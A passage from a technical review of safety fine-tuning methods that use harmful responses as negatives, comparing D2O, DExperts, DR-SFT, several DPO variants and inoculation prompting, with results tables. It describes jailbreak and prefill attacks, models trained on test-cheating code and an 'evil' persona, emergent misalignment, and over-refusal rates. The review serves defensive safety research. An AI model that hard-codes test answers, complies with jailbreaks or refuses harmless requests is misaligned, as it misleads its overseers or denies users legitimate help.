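where y₁ to y_K are the model's own samples, y⁻ is the human-labelled negative, and α and β are constants. This resembles DPO with an average of K samples in place of the chosen response. If one sample happens to be harmful, the others dilute its effect.

The experiments fine-tuned Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, using about 14,000 negatives from PKU-SafeRLHF and 11 samples per prompt. Reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness in arbitrary units. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers over Alpaca's.

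| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | MMLU | Preferred to Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | 38.6 | n/a |
| Gradient ascent on negatives | 1.21 | −12.01 | 38.6 | 20.1% |
| D2O without the samples | −0.91 | −13.49 | not reported | 34.3% |
| SFT on the samples alone | −1.44 | −13.53 | 27.0 | 40.7% |
| DPO on samples and negatives | −2.97 | −11.88 | 38.6 | 52.4% |
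| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 38.7 | 61.8% |

Removing the samples essentially turns D2O into NPO, so the third row shows how NPO performs on harmful responses. NPO did much better than gradient ascent, but worse than SFT that used the samples and no negatives.

SFT on the samples is the closest condition to deleting the negatives. Adding the negatives, through either DPO or D2O, made the model less harmful and avoided the 12-point fall on MMLU. SFT also lacks the reference model that constrains the other two methods, so part of the difference may come from the loss function. The comparison still gives developers more reason to keep negatives than any of the dialogue experiments do.

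Duan and colleagues generated the samples under varied instructions, including moral ones, which made the samples safer than the model's usual answers. Without these instructions, the harmfulness score was 1.09, barely better than the original model's. The negatives helped a great deal when training also included safer responses to contrast them with, but very little otherwise.

D2O reduced helpfulness somewhat, but adding quality-checked answers may offset this. In an experiment on Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, adding answers that GPT-4o had checked raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78 and barely changed harmfulness (−15.13 to −15.35). The harmfulness scorer was trained on the same family of data as the negatives, which probably biases the scores in D2O's favour. However, two human raters who judged answers to 200 prompts also found D2O the least harmful of the three models they compared.

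### Steering away from a model trained on harmful text

In the remaining methods, training raises the probability of harmful text, but in a model that no user talks to. DExperts, which Liu, Sap and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the best-known version. It fine-tunes one copy of a language model on acceptable text (the expert) and another on toxic text (the anti-expert). When the main model generates a response, its score for each possible next token becomes

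s = s_main + α(s_expert − s_anti)

with α setting the strength. Words that the expert and anti-expert find equally likely keep their original scores, so the correction falls mostly on words that distinguish toxic text from acceptable text. The main model's own parameters don't change, and every token requires a computation by all three models.

Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, used a simpler rule. They scored a third of OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, with Perspective API, then continued training separate copies of GPT-2 on its most toxic and least toxic documents. During generation, they compared each token's probability under the main model and the toxic one. If the probability was higher under the toxic model by d, they multiplied the main model's probability by e^(−100d). For example, a token with a probability of 0.02 in the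 main model and 0.05 in the toxic one is reduced to about 5% of its original probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

The experiment includes a model that continued training on only the non-toxic documents, which is a fair approximation of deleting the toxic ones. The shares of toxic continuations below are for 1,225 prompts chosen because they reliably lead language models to produce toxic text.

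| Main model | No steering | Steered away from a model trained on the most toxic 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 38.9% | 32.0% |
| Trained on the least toxic 2% | 16.5% | 8.8% |
| Trained on the least toxic 5% | 11.2% | 5.75% |

Most of the improvement came from good text, but the toxic documents then roughly halved the remaining toxicity. A developer who had discarded them would have been left with 11.2%. Park and Rudzicz did not measure fluency, although a rule that suppresses tokens this sharply could easily damage the text, and a low toxicity score would not reveal the damage. They also used Perspective API both to select the training documents and to score the results.

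A harmful model can instead help during training, so that the finished assistant runs alone. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, designed Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT) for developers who fine-tune on data that may contain undetected harmful text. They fine-tune a copy of a safe chat model on 2,500 unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, which takes about a minute on four high-end chips. For every token in the new dataset, they then compare its probability under the safe model, p₊, with its probability under the unsafe copy, p₋. With the small value of β that they use, DR-SFT is close to ordinary SFT in which each token's gradient has the weight

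w = min(1, 2p₊/(p₊ + p₋))

A token has a weight of 1 if both models give it the same probability. If the unsafe copy gives it ten times the probability that the other model does, the weight is 0.18, and at a hundred times it is 0.02. The weight never falls below zero, so the method mostly ignores harmful tokens and doesn't push the assistant away from them, despite its origins in DPO. The developer still has to keep one set of harmful responses in order to, in effect, remove another set token by token.

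An and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on unsafe responses from BeaverTails. The model complied with 62.5% of harmful requests after ordinary SFT and 14.3% after DR-SFT. When they fine-tuned it on a harmless task, summarising conversations, it complied with 22.1% after ordinary SFT and 2.1% after DR-SFT. The summaries' score fell from 51.6 to 50.4, and two other models lost about 3 points each.

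Results varied more when otherwise useful training examples contained harmful material, much of which safety classifiers miss. In one such test, DR-SFT cut Llama's rate from 37.7% to 2.9%, but in another it cut Gemma-3-4B's rate only from 90.0% to 75.4%. The method depends on the unsafe copy having been trained on the relevant kinds of harm, since it can identify harmful tokens only if the copy assigns them a higher probability than the safe model does. The baselines were ordinary SFT and two other defences, none of which deletes flagged examples before training.

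An and colleagues also varied the number of unsafe responses used to create the unsafe copy. The attack success rate after fine-tuning on BeaverTails was 14.3% with 2,500 responses, 14.5% with 1,000, 15.1% with 500 and 19.8% with 250. The first two figures are practically the same, because repeat runs with 2,500 varied by about 0.4 points. For this purpose, a developer with 100,000 flagged responses could probably delete nearly all of them if the few hundred left still covered the main kinds of harm.

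### Near misses

Which negative examples are kept may matter as much as how many. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied this using questions with right and wrong answers. Their tasks test correctness rather than harm, but their design isolates the effect of negative examples unusually well.

Their model, Likra, has two parts, both made by adding a small set of trainable weights to the same pretrained model. One part trains on questions with correct answers and the other on questions with incorrect ones. Each raises the probability of the answers it sees. To choose among the options for a new question, Likra computes

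score = log π₊(answer) − log π₋(answer)

and takes the highest. A wrong answer thus acts as a negative only through the minus sign, as toxic text does in DExperts.

On ARC, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60.0% before training and 66.3% after training on 6,615 correct answers. Likra, which was also trained on an equal number of incorrect answers, scored 81.2%. Training on the correct answers alone is equivalent to removing the negatives, so keeping them added about 15 points. Results were similar on a second benchmark and with two other models.

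Most of the gain came suddenly. Going from 64 to 128 incorrect answers raised accuracy by nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct ones added less than 1 point on average. The claim that a negative example can be worth ten positive ones is based on this difference, and it holds only between about 64 and 256 training examples, for a model that already knows much of the material. Likra did nearly as well when an untrained copy of Mistral replaced the part trained on correct answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, and must have helped it use what it had learned in pretraining.

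Hamdan and Yuret compared three kinds of wrong answer: near misses, answers to other science questions, and text from an unrelated test, such as a phrase about playing the piano. For a question about which substance is a compound, the correct answer is table salt and a near miss is salt water. Near misses worked best, but even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, higher than with training on correct answers alone. So part of Likra's advantage has little to do with learning from mistakes. Subtracting the second part's score may cancel a preference for answers that sound likely in any context.

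Training on correct answers made those answers more probable but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. The part trained on wrong answers learned from these near misses to tell the two apart, although it had never trained on a correct answer.

If the same holds for harm, the most useful flagged responses are those that a careless reader would accept, such as polite instructions for getting into someone else's account. A collection of slurs would be much less useful. But Likra only ranks existing answers, and Hamdan and Yuret say it is hard to use for generating text. Its two parts are also trained separately, which rules out the likelihood displacement that pairs of similar answers can cause in DPO. A near miss could therefore be very useful for training a harm detector but risky in a preference pair.

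## Experiments with harmful responses as the rejected half of a pair

A developer who has a safe answer to a flagged prompt can fine-tune on that answer alone. Keeping the harmful response as the rejected half of a pair makes sense only if it gives better results. Most researchers don't compare the two methods fairly, because they run SFT first and then DPO, which gives the DPO model extra training as well as extra data.

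### What the rejected response adds

The Hausa study, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, at first seems to offer the best support for using harmful responses as the rejected half of a pair. It compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, after SFT on safe answers, and after SFT followed by DPO. One set of runs used 3,000 human-corrected examples, and the other added 7,000 raw machine translations. An AI judge rated helpfulness on harmless prompts and the language quality of refusals, which the table gives on a scale from 0 to 1.

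| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Adding DPO cut false refusals from 40.5% to 11.0% at the same rate of refusing harmful prompts, as we would expect if pairs teach a model which prompts to refuse. But the untrained model's false refusal rate was already 9.6%, and DPO brought the model back almost exactly to its starting point on every measure. The untrained model often failed to engage with Hausa prompts at all, and a judge will count an incoherent answer to a harmful prompt as safe. DPO may therefore have taught the model when to refuse or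 just made its Hausa worse.

Two other experiments found that DPO reduced unsafe responses but increased over-refusal or lowered accuracy. In *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), applying DPO to a Llama-3-8B model after SFT lowered unsafe answers from 9.5% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 9.5% to 13.4%, although the researchers had tried to balance the types of request in the data. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO with a purpose-built recipe for choosing pairs raised the rate of safe responses from 86.0% to 94.2% on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and from 96.0% to 97.0% on BeaverTails. MMLU accuracy fell from 34.5% to 33.1%. Standard sampling of pairs produced a model that was 100% safe but had accuracy as low as 51.8% on an over-refusal test.

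None of these experiments continued SFT for as long as DPO ran. Duan and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison. In their experiment, DPO on a model's own samples and human-labelled negatives did better than SFT on the samples alone on measures of both harmfulness and general knowledge.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) got the opposite result in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* with a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model. They tried DPO three times, and each time the model kept complying with harmful requests. In the best-documented attempt, each pair had a refusal as the preferred response and a harmful answer from the model itself as the rejected one. After 153 steps, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

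The training log helps explain this. With β at 0.1, the chosen responses had gained about 8.5 in log-probability, which makes a refusal roughly 5,000 times as probable as before. But a gain spread over a whole refusal can still leave its opening words less probable than the opening of a compliant answer, and the opening usually determines whether the model refuses or complies. Menezes and colleagues conclude that developers should never take DPO's margin as a sign of success without checking what the model generates.

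Before safety SFT, the second-generation model refused only 1–3% of harmful requests, and a third attempt at DPO, on public preference data, had not fixed this. The final SFT mix contained 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to benign requests and 1,700 general examples. After training on it, the model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. When Menezes and colleagues raised the share of general data from 10% to 50%, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 87.5%, a difference of two prompts out of 16. Ordinary helpful examples can therefore teach a model much of the boundary between refusing and answering, which advocates of pairs attribute to the rejected half.

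DPO can nevertheless teach refusal without prior safety SFT. Kumar and colleagues started from three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety guardrails had been removed. Standard DPO cut harmful responses from 85% to 23.5%, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts. Over-refusal was at most 1.6% on XSTest, whose harmless prompts superficially resemble unsafe ones. Kumar and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times that of the Manacá attempt and trained for over 1,000 steps, so that attempt may have failed largely from too little training. Their models had also been able to refuse before the guardrails were removed, which probably made refusal easier to restore.

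### Chosen quality and rejected quality

Some researchers have tried to work out which half of the pair matters more. Let p⁺ be the distribution that the chosen responses come from and p⁻ the distribution of the rejected ones. If DPO reaches its optimum, the trained model satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × (p⁺(y)/p⁻(y))^(1/β)

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that when β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, p⁻ equals π₀, the two cancel, and the optimum is p⁺. SFT on the chosen responses has the same optimum, so the rejected responses don't change the optimum in this case.

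Developers usually set β nearer 0.1, however, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain kind of request 20% of the time, and 60% of the chosen responses are refusals. The optimum for SFT would be a 60% refusal rate. For DPO with rejected responses from the reference model, it would be nearly 100%, because refusals are three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and 3¹⁰ is about 59,000. This amplification is useful on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones even a slight excess of refusals among the chosen responses could make a model refuse far too often. In practice, training stops well short of the optimum, so the effect should be weaker.

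*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also argues that making the rejected response worse has limited benefit once the two responses differ enough. Much of the apparent benefit of a wide gap may come from the chosen response, which tends to be better in such pairs.

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, also treat the quality of the chosen response as more important than that of the rejected one. If DPO lowers the probability of a good response, the model can still produce many other good ones, but if it raises the probability of a bad response, every better one loses probability. Their method therefore drops a pair whenever a reward model scores the chosen response below the current answer of the model being trained, and this improved DPO on general preference data. The argument is weaker for safety, because refusals resemble one another much more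 than good answers to ordinary questions do, so penalising one good refusal may well suppress the others.

More pairs do not necessarily give better results. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B did better after DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs than after DPO on the earlier, larger dataset. In the same study, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO had an over-refusal rate of 69.2%.

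### When both responses are refusals

DPO can also undo the behaviour a developer is trying to teach. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues tried to make two fairly safe chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals, and when both responses were of the same type, a general reward model chose the preferred one. They trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

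On the training prompts, DPO cut Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual tradeoff between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

The preference pairs themselves can make a model more likely to comply with harmful prompts. Both models already refused most of these prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over a similar one lowered the probability of both and made compliant answers more likely. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model was not the cause.

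Razin and colleagues then trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases. If developers have two flagged responses to the same prompt and no safe one, training the model to prefer the less harmful response can therefore make it comply more often.

Adding an SFT term for the chosen responses stopped the refusal rate from falling. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which tend to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, raised the refusal rate by more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. DPO on the human-labelled pairs from other models also did not lower the refusal rate.

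The experiment is therefore evidence against training on near-identical pairs, not against using harmful text as the rejected half. It is even a reason to keep harmful responses, because removing every harmful answer from this dataset would have left the pairs of two refusals, and running DPO on those alone was enough to cause the failure.

### Changing the loss

An SFT term may prevent displacement mostly by outweighing DPO. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) compare the gradients that the two losses apply to the chosen response. The SFT gradient has a constant weight, α, while DPO's weight never exceeds β. At the common settings of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the SFT term is at least ten times as strong, and the ratio grows as DPO's weight falls. Training is then close to SFT with a mild penalty on the rejected response. With a much smaller α, the SFT term no longer prevents displacement.

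Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, changes the rejected half. DPO can reduce its loss indefinitely by driving the rejected response's probability toward zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. Bounded-DPO replaces π(y⁻) in the loss with a mixture

M = λπ(y⁻) + (1 − λ)π₀(y⁻)

where λ is between 0 and 1. M can't fall below (1 − λ)π₀(y⁻), so after a point the loss can fall further only if the chosen response becomes more probable.

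The mixture also gives the chosen response a floor. If training on a single pair never increases the loss, then π(y⁺)/M must stay at or above its starting value, π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻). Combining this with the limit on M gives

π(y⁺) ≥ (1 − λ)π₀(y⁺)

With λ at 0.5, a refusal that starts with a probability of 0.60 can't drop below 0.30. That still allows a large fall, and the guarantee doesn't extend to training on many pairs at once. Cho and colleagues report that Bounded-DPO outperformed existing methods, but they were trying to improve preference training in general, not to reduce harm.

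SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a safety label for each response. As Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, describe it, SafeDPO swaps the two responses if only the chosen one is unsafe and discards the pair if both are. For a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, it subtracts a constant Δ from the margin m in the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(m − Δ)

The push then stays strong until the gap between the responses is wider than DPO would require. SafeDPO removes pairs of two harmful answers but keeps pairs of two refusals, which were the main cause of the failure in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

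Balanced DPO, which Zhao and colleagues propose, gives the two halves different weights. It first estimates how much the prompt tells the model about each response, using mutual information: the model's uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, minus its uncertainty with the prompt. If I⁺ and I⁻ are the values for the chosen and rejected responses, their terms in the margin are multiplied by

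λ⁺ = 2(I⁻)^a / ((I⁺)^a + (I⁻)^a) and λ⁻ = 2(I⁺)^a / ((I⁺)^a + (I⁻)^a)

where a is 1.5. The response that the model understands better gets less weight. If I⁺ is twice I⁻, for example, the chosen response has a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one 1.48. A further scaling factor keeps the overall push as strong as in standard DPO.

Zhao and colleagues found that, on unsafe prompts, models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe response than with the harmful one. So for flagged prompts, Balanced DPO usually puts more weight on the harmful response than DPO does.

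They trained three models on 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and to two attacks, GCG (described earlier) and PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request.

| Model and test | Before | DPO | SafeDPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, StrongReject | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
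| Qwen2-7B, GCG | 97.4 | 93.5 | 90.9 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, PAIR | 58.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 |
| Mistral-7B, StrongReject | 47.1 | 70.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 77.0 | 65.3 | 46.7 | 81.8 |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 32.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, StrongReject | 67.5 | 78.9 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 75.4 | 90.5 | 79.2 | 90.9 |
| Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 44.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 |

SafeDPO was slightly safer than DPO on direct requests but less safe under GCG for all three models. Balanced DPO had the best score in every row, though some leads are tiny. Under PAIR, its lead over DPO on Qwen is two prompts out of 50. Scores on school mathematics stayed within about a point of DPO's.

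Zhao and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so a model that refused every request would score 100% throughout the table. It is also unclear how much the balancing itself contributed. On Qwen, the weights alone raised the StrongReject score from DPO's 84.0% to 85.3% and the scaling factor alone to 86.6%, but together they raised it to 92.0%.

Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, starts from the gradient they want and works back to a loss:

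L = −log σ(log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) + τ) + β Σ log cosh(½ log(π(y)/π₀(y)))

The sum covers both responses, and τ is a positive constant, set to 1. The second term pulls both responses back toward their original probabilities, but its strength is capped, so it can't dominate training.

The first term measures whether the model currently gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, whereas DPO's measures whether the gap has widened since training began. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore have little effect on training. In the earlier example of a harmful answer with a probability of 0.001 and a refusal with 0.249, Suan would give the pair a weight of about 0.0015, which nearly eliminates the squeezing that very improbable negatives can cause. A possible drawback is that long texts have low probabilities, so a detailed harmful answer can look improbable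 next to a short refusal even when the model usually complies.

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared the methods on base models from eight families. They first fine-tuned each model on general instructions, then trained it on preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO and SafeDPO gave strong safety but increased over-refusal and made answers less useful. IPO, which trains toward a fixed gap between preferred and rejected responses instead of widening it without limit, refused few harmless requests but improved safety only slightly. Suan came close to DPO's safety without either of DPO's drawbacks. They chose Suan's settings through their own tests but ran the other methods with default settings, which gave Suan an advantage.

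### Easy pairs before hard ones

Kumar and colleagues leave the DPO loss as it is and change the order of the data. They have the untrained model answer each prompt, then use a sentence encoder to measure how similar its answer is to each half of the pair:

d = similarity to the chosen response − similarity to the rejected response

Pairs with a high d are easy, because the model already answers safely. The Staged-Competence method sorts the pairs from easy to hard and divides them into three stages. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones, with about half available after a quarter of the steps. Between stages, the current model becomes the new reference model. This resets every margin to zero, so the push on the responses starts again.

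The table gives averages over the three models. A prefill attack makes the model begin its response with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Method | Harmful responses | Prefill attack succeeds | GCG attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.9% | 86.3% | 67.8% |
| Standard DPO | 23.5% | 45.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% | 40.8% | 18.9% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
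| Gradual admission, no stages | 13.9% | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% | 22.6% | 8.8% |

Gradual admission alone accounted for most of the reduction in harmful responses, and adding stages reduced them further. The average success rate of five attacks fell from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9%. MMLU scores were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with standard DPO, and over-refusal stayed between 0% and 1.1%. Harmful responses fell more for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data, from 29.7% to 7.5%.

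The prefill results suggest that harmful rejected responses may directly train a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, which safe answers can't do. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in harmful responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 9.0 with Staged-Competence and 3.3 with standard DPO. A dataset of refusals doesn't include the middle of a harmful answer, so a model trained on it gets no direct training in stopping there. Without a comparison with SFT, though, this explanation is plausible but not established.

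These models also started out producing unusually many harmful responses. When Kumar and colleagues used the original versions, with their safety training intact, harmful responses were already rare, and the staged method could remove only a few.

### Where the two responses come from

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, directly tested the effect of where each half of the pair comes from. They ran DPO with 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had already been through SFT on general and safety data. They then gave each model 100 harmful prompts and counted the responses to which GPT-4o gave the highest harmfulness rating. The last column shows the average over the six models.

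| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of the model's own answers | 14% |
| Best answer from 11 models | Worst answer from 11 models | 22% |
| Dataset's chosen response | Dataset's rejected response | 26% |
| Best answer from six similar-sized models | Worst answer from the same six | 28% |
| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own answer | 54% |
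| Larger model's answer | Model's own answer | 55% |
| Dataset's chosen response | Model's own answer | 57% |

The third row and the last row have the same chosen responses. Replacing the dataset's rejected responses with the model's own answers more than doubled the attack success rate, so on-policy negatives are not always better.

Wang and colleagues think that mixed sources let the model reduce the loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning anything about safety. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs dropped close to zero within a few steps. Yet the obvious differences in style don't explain the result. On Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 51% with the dataset's chosen responses, 49% after the researchers matched the lengths of the two halves, 60% after they cleaned up formatting, and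 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt.

A simpler reason may be that DPO pushed the models away from safe answers in the three worst conditions. The rejected response in those conditions was whatever the model had said, with no check that it was harmful. Some of those answers were probably safe, since the models had already had some safety training. In the two pooled conditions and the self-generated one, a reward model compared the responses before one was chosen and the other rejected. The experiment can't separate the effect of mixed sources from that of unchecked negatives.

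Bilibili's Index model had the opposite problem. Li and colleagues found that using human-written refusals as chosen responses inflated the model's refusal rate and caused forgetting, while using refusals the model wrote itself did neither. They give no figures for this comparison.

The same shortcut could explain why the Index model refused too much while the models in *More is Less* refused too little. If a model learns to prefer the human writer's style and that writer always refuses, the model will refuse more of everything. If the writer often answers the question, imitating the style won't stop the model from complying.

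Using the model's own responses for both halves avoids the shortcut, but a safer model produces fewer harmful answers to reject, so more of its pairs consist of two refusals, as happened in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Responses from other sources can then work better, provided both halves are similar in origin. Kumar and colleagues took their pairs from public datasets, and DPO on them still greatly reduced harm.

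### Building a useful pair

For the question about the ex-boyfriend's Facebook login, the rejected response would ideally be five reset steps that the current model wrote. The chosen response should come from the same model, perhaps under a system prompt that tells it to decline, mention privacy and suggest mutual friends. Someone then has to check each response separately, because the better of the two can still be unsafe. Kumar and colleagues kept only 11.8% of the pairs in two public datasets after requiring a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

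If the model no longer produces the reset steps, the developer can take them from another model, ideally taking the refusal from that model too. A second refusal is not a good substitute for the harmful answer. When no suitable harmful answer is available, SFT on the refusal is safer.

The dataset also needs harmless prompts similar to the flagged one, such as a question about resetting one's own password, with helpful answers as the targets. The Manacá results suggest that ordinary SFT examples can serve this purpose. Before trusting the result, the developer should have the trained model answer new prompts of both kinds, since a model can show a wide margin on the training pairs and still give the five steps.

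## Experiments with harmful text kept under a label or warning

Training on a labelled response still teaches the model to produce it, so the label alone has to prevent the model from producing harmful text in ordinary use. Conditional training achieved this in pretraining. In fine-tuning, the result depends heavily on where the label goes and what else the model trains on.

### Warnings that the model learns to repeat

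In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on clean code mixed with material about security flaws. One version of the data presented insecure code as correct, and another wrapped such code in warnings like "DO NOT USE". Each model then answered new coding requests, such as writing a database query.

| Material added to the clean code | Insecure outputs | Outputs containing the warning format |
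|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code, no warning | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with a warning | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about security flaws, no code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions in stories and news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that the warning gave essentially no protection, because the rate of insecure output with it (76.7%) did not differ significantly from the rate without it (83.3%). But all six rates of insecure output are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition, with 23 insecure outputs with the warning and 25 without it. In a sample that small, even a fall from 25 to 18 would not be significant by the usual test. The 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 14. The warning could therefore have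 helped a fair amount, and the experiment doesn't show that training with it is equivalent to training without it.

It does show that the warned examples failed as negatives. If the sample size is right, insecure outputs rose from 5 in 30 before training to 23 in 30 after it, which is far too large a rise to be chance. (The apparent doubling from prose descriptions, from 5 to 10, could easily be chance.)

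The last column suggests that this happens because the warning was part of the text the model learned to produce. The model now writes "DO NOT USE" itself and continues with the code that followed it in training, so a developer can't prevent this by leaving the warning out of the prompt.

Enkhbayar's explanation is that models represent warning about bad code the same way they represent writing it. In a different model, Gemma-2-2B, an internal feature linked to code execution was about equally active for insecure code with and without a warning, and much less active for secure code. But a feature that tracks insecure code would be active in both insecure cases even if the model perfectly distinguished warning about such code from writing it.

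### Asking for the bad response during training

Inoculation prompting puts the label in the prompt, where the developer can later leave it out. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, start with prompts x and responses y that show both a useful skill and an unwanted behaviour. They proceed as follows:

1. Write several instructions that request the unwanted behaviour, and see which one draws the most of it from the untrained model.
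2. Insert that instruction into every training prompt, turning x into x′, and leave the responses alone.
3. Run ordinary SFT on the pairs (x′, y).
4. Use the finished model with the original prompts, optionally adding an instruction to behave well.

In their toxicity experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on 24,000 Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions they tried lowered the model's harassment score compared with ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation API, did not. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" lowered the score more than "Write a harassing response".

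Another experiment trained a model on programming solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. Even when every training example cheated, the model trained with two of the four instructions solved more problems properly than it had before training. The cheating solutions had presumably still helped it learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

This is the best case for inoculation, because the bad responses also contained something worth learning that would have been lost if they were deleted. If a model can learn only harmful behavior from a flagged response, training on it brings risks with little benefit.

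Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the method can be selective. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish mathematics answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered ordinary prompts in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

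Tan and colleagues then trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This almost eliminated emergent misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. They suggest that the prompt blocked only the broad malice because that was what it described. A developer who labelled the five Facebook reset steps "evil" might likewise prevent broader misalignment but still get a model that gives the steps.

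### Why the label has to describe the harm

Tan and colleagues think that an inoculation prompt works by making the bad response less surprising. The mathematics of SFT supports this. A training step of size 1 raises the score of the target token by one minus its current probability. If a model would write the first word of an insult with probability 0.02, the step raises that word's score by 0.98. If the prompt requests an insult and this raises the probability to 0.50, the step raises the score by only 0.50. Training then changes the model less, and the change is less likely to spread to prompts without the request.

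Irrelevant labels should therefore fail, and they mostly do. Wichers and colleagues found that "Do not write any code in C#" protected much less well than a request to cheat. In three of their four settings, with one model in each, the prompts that drew out the most bad behaviour beforehand also tended to protect best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fourth setting, cheating on code, the correlation was 0.57 for Mixtral, but prompts could not be compared this way for the Qwen2 base model because none drew out any cheating. Small changes in wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

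In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation with preventative steering, which adds a vector representing the bad trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers from an "evil" persona and had an AI judge score the trait from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 with no defence, and neutral prompts barely lowered it. Inoculation reduced it to 31.6 and steering to 33.3.

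The inoculation prompts lowered the training loss on the evil answers, as Tan and colleagues' account predicts. But steering could raise that loss and still protect the model, so a lower loss isn't necessary for this kind of defence.

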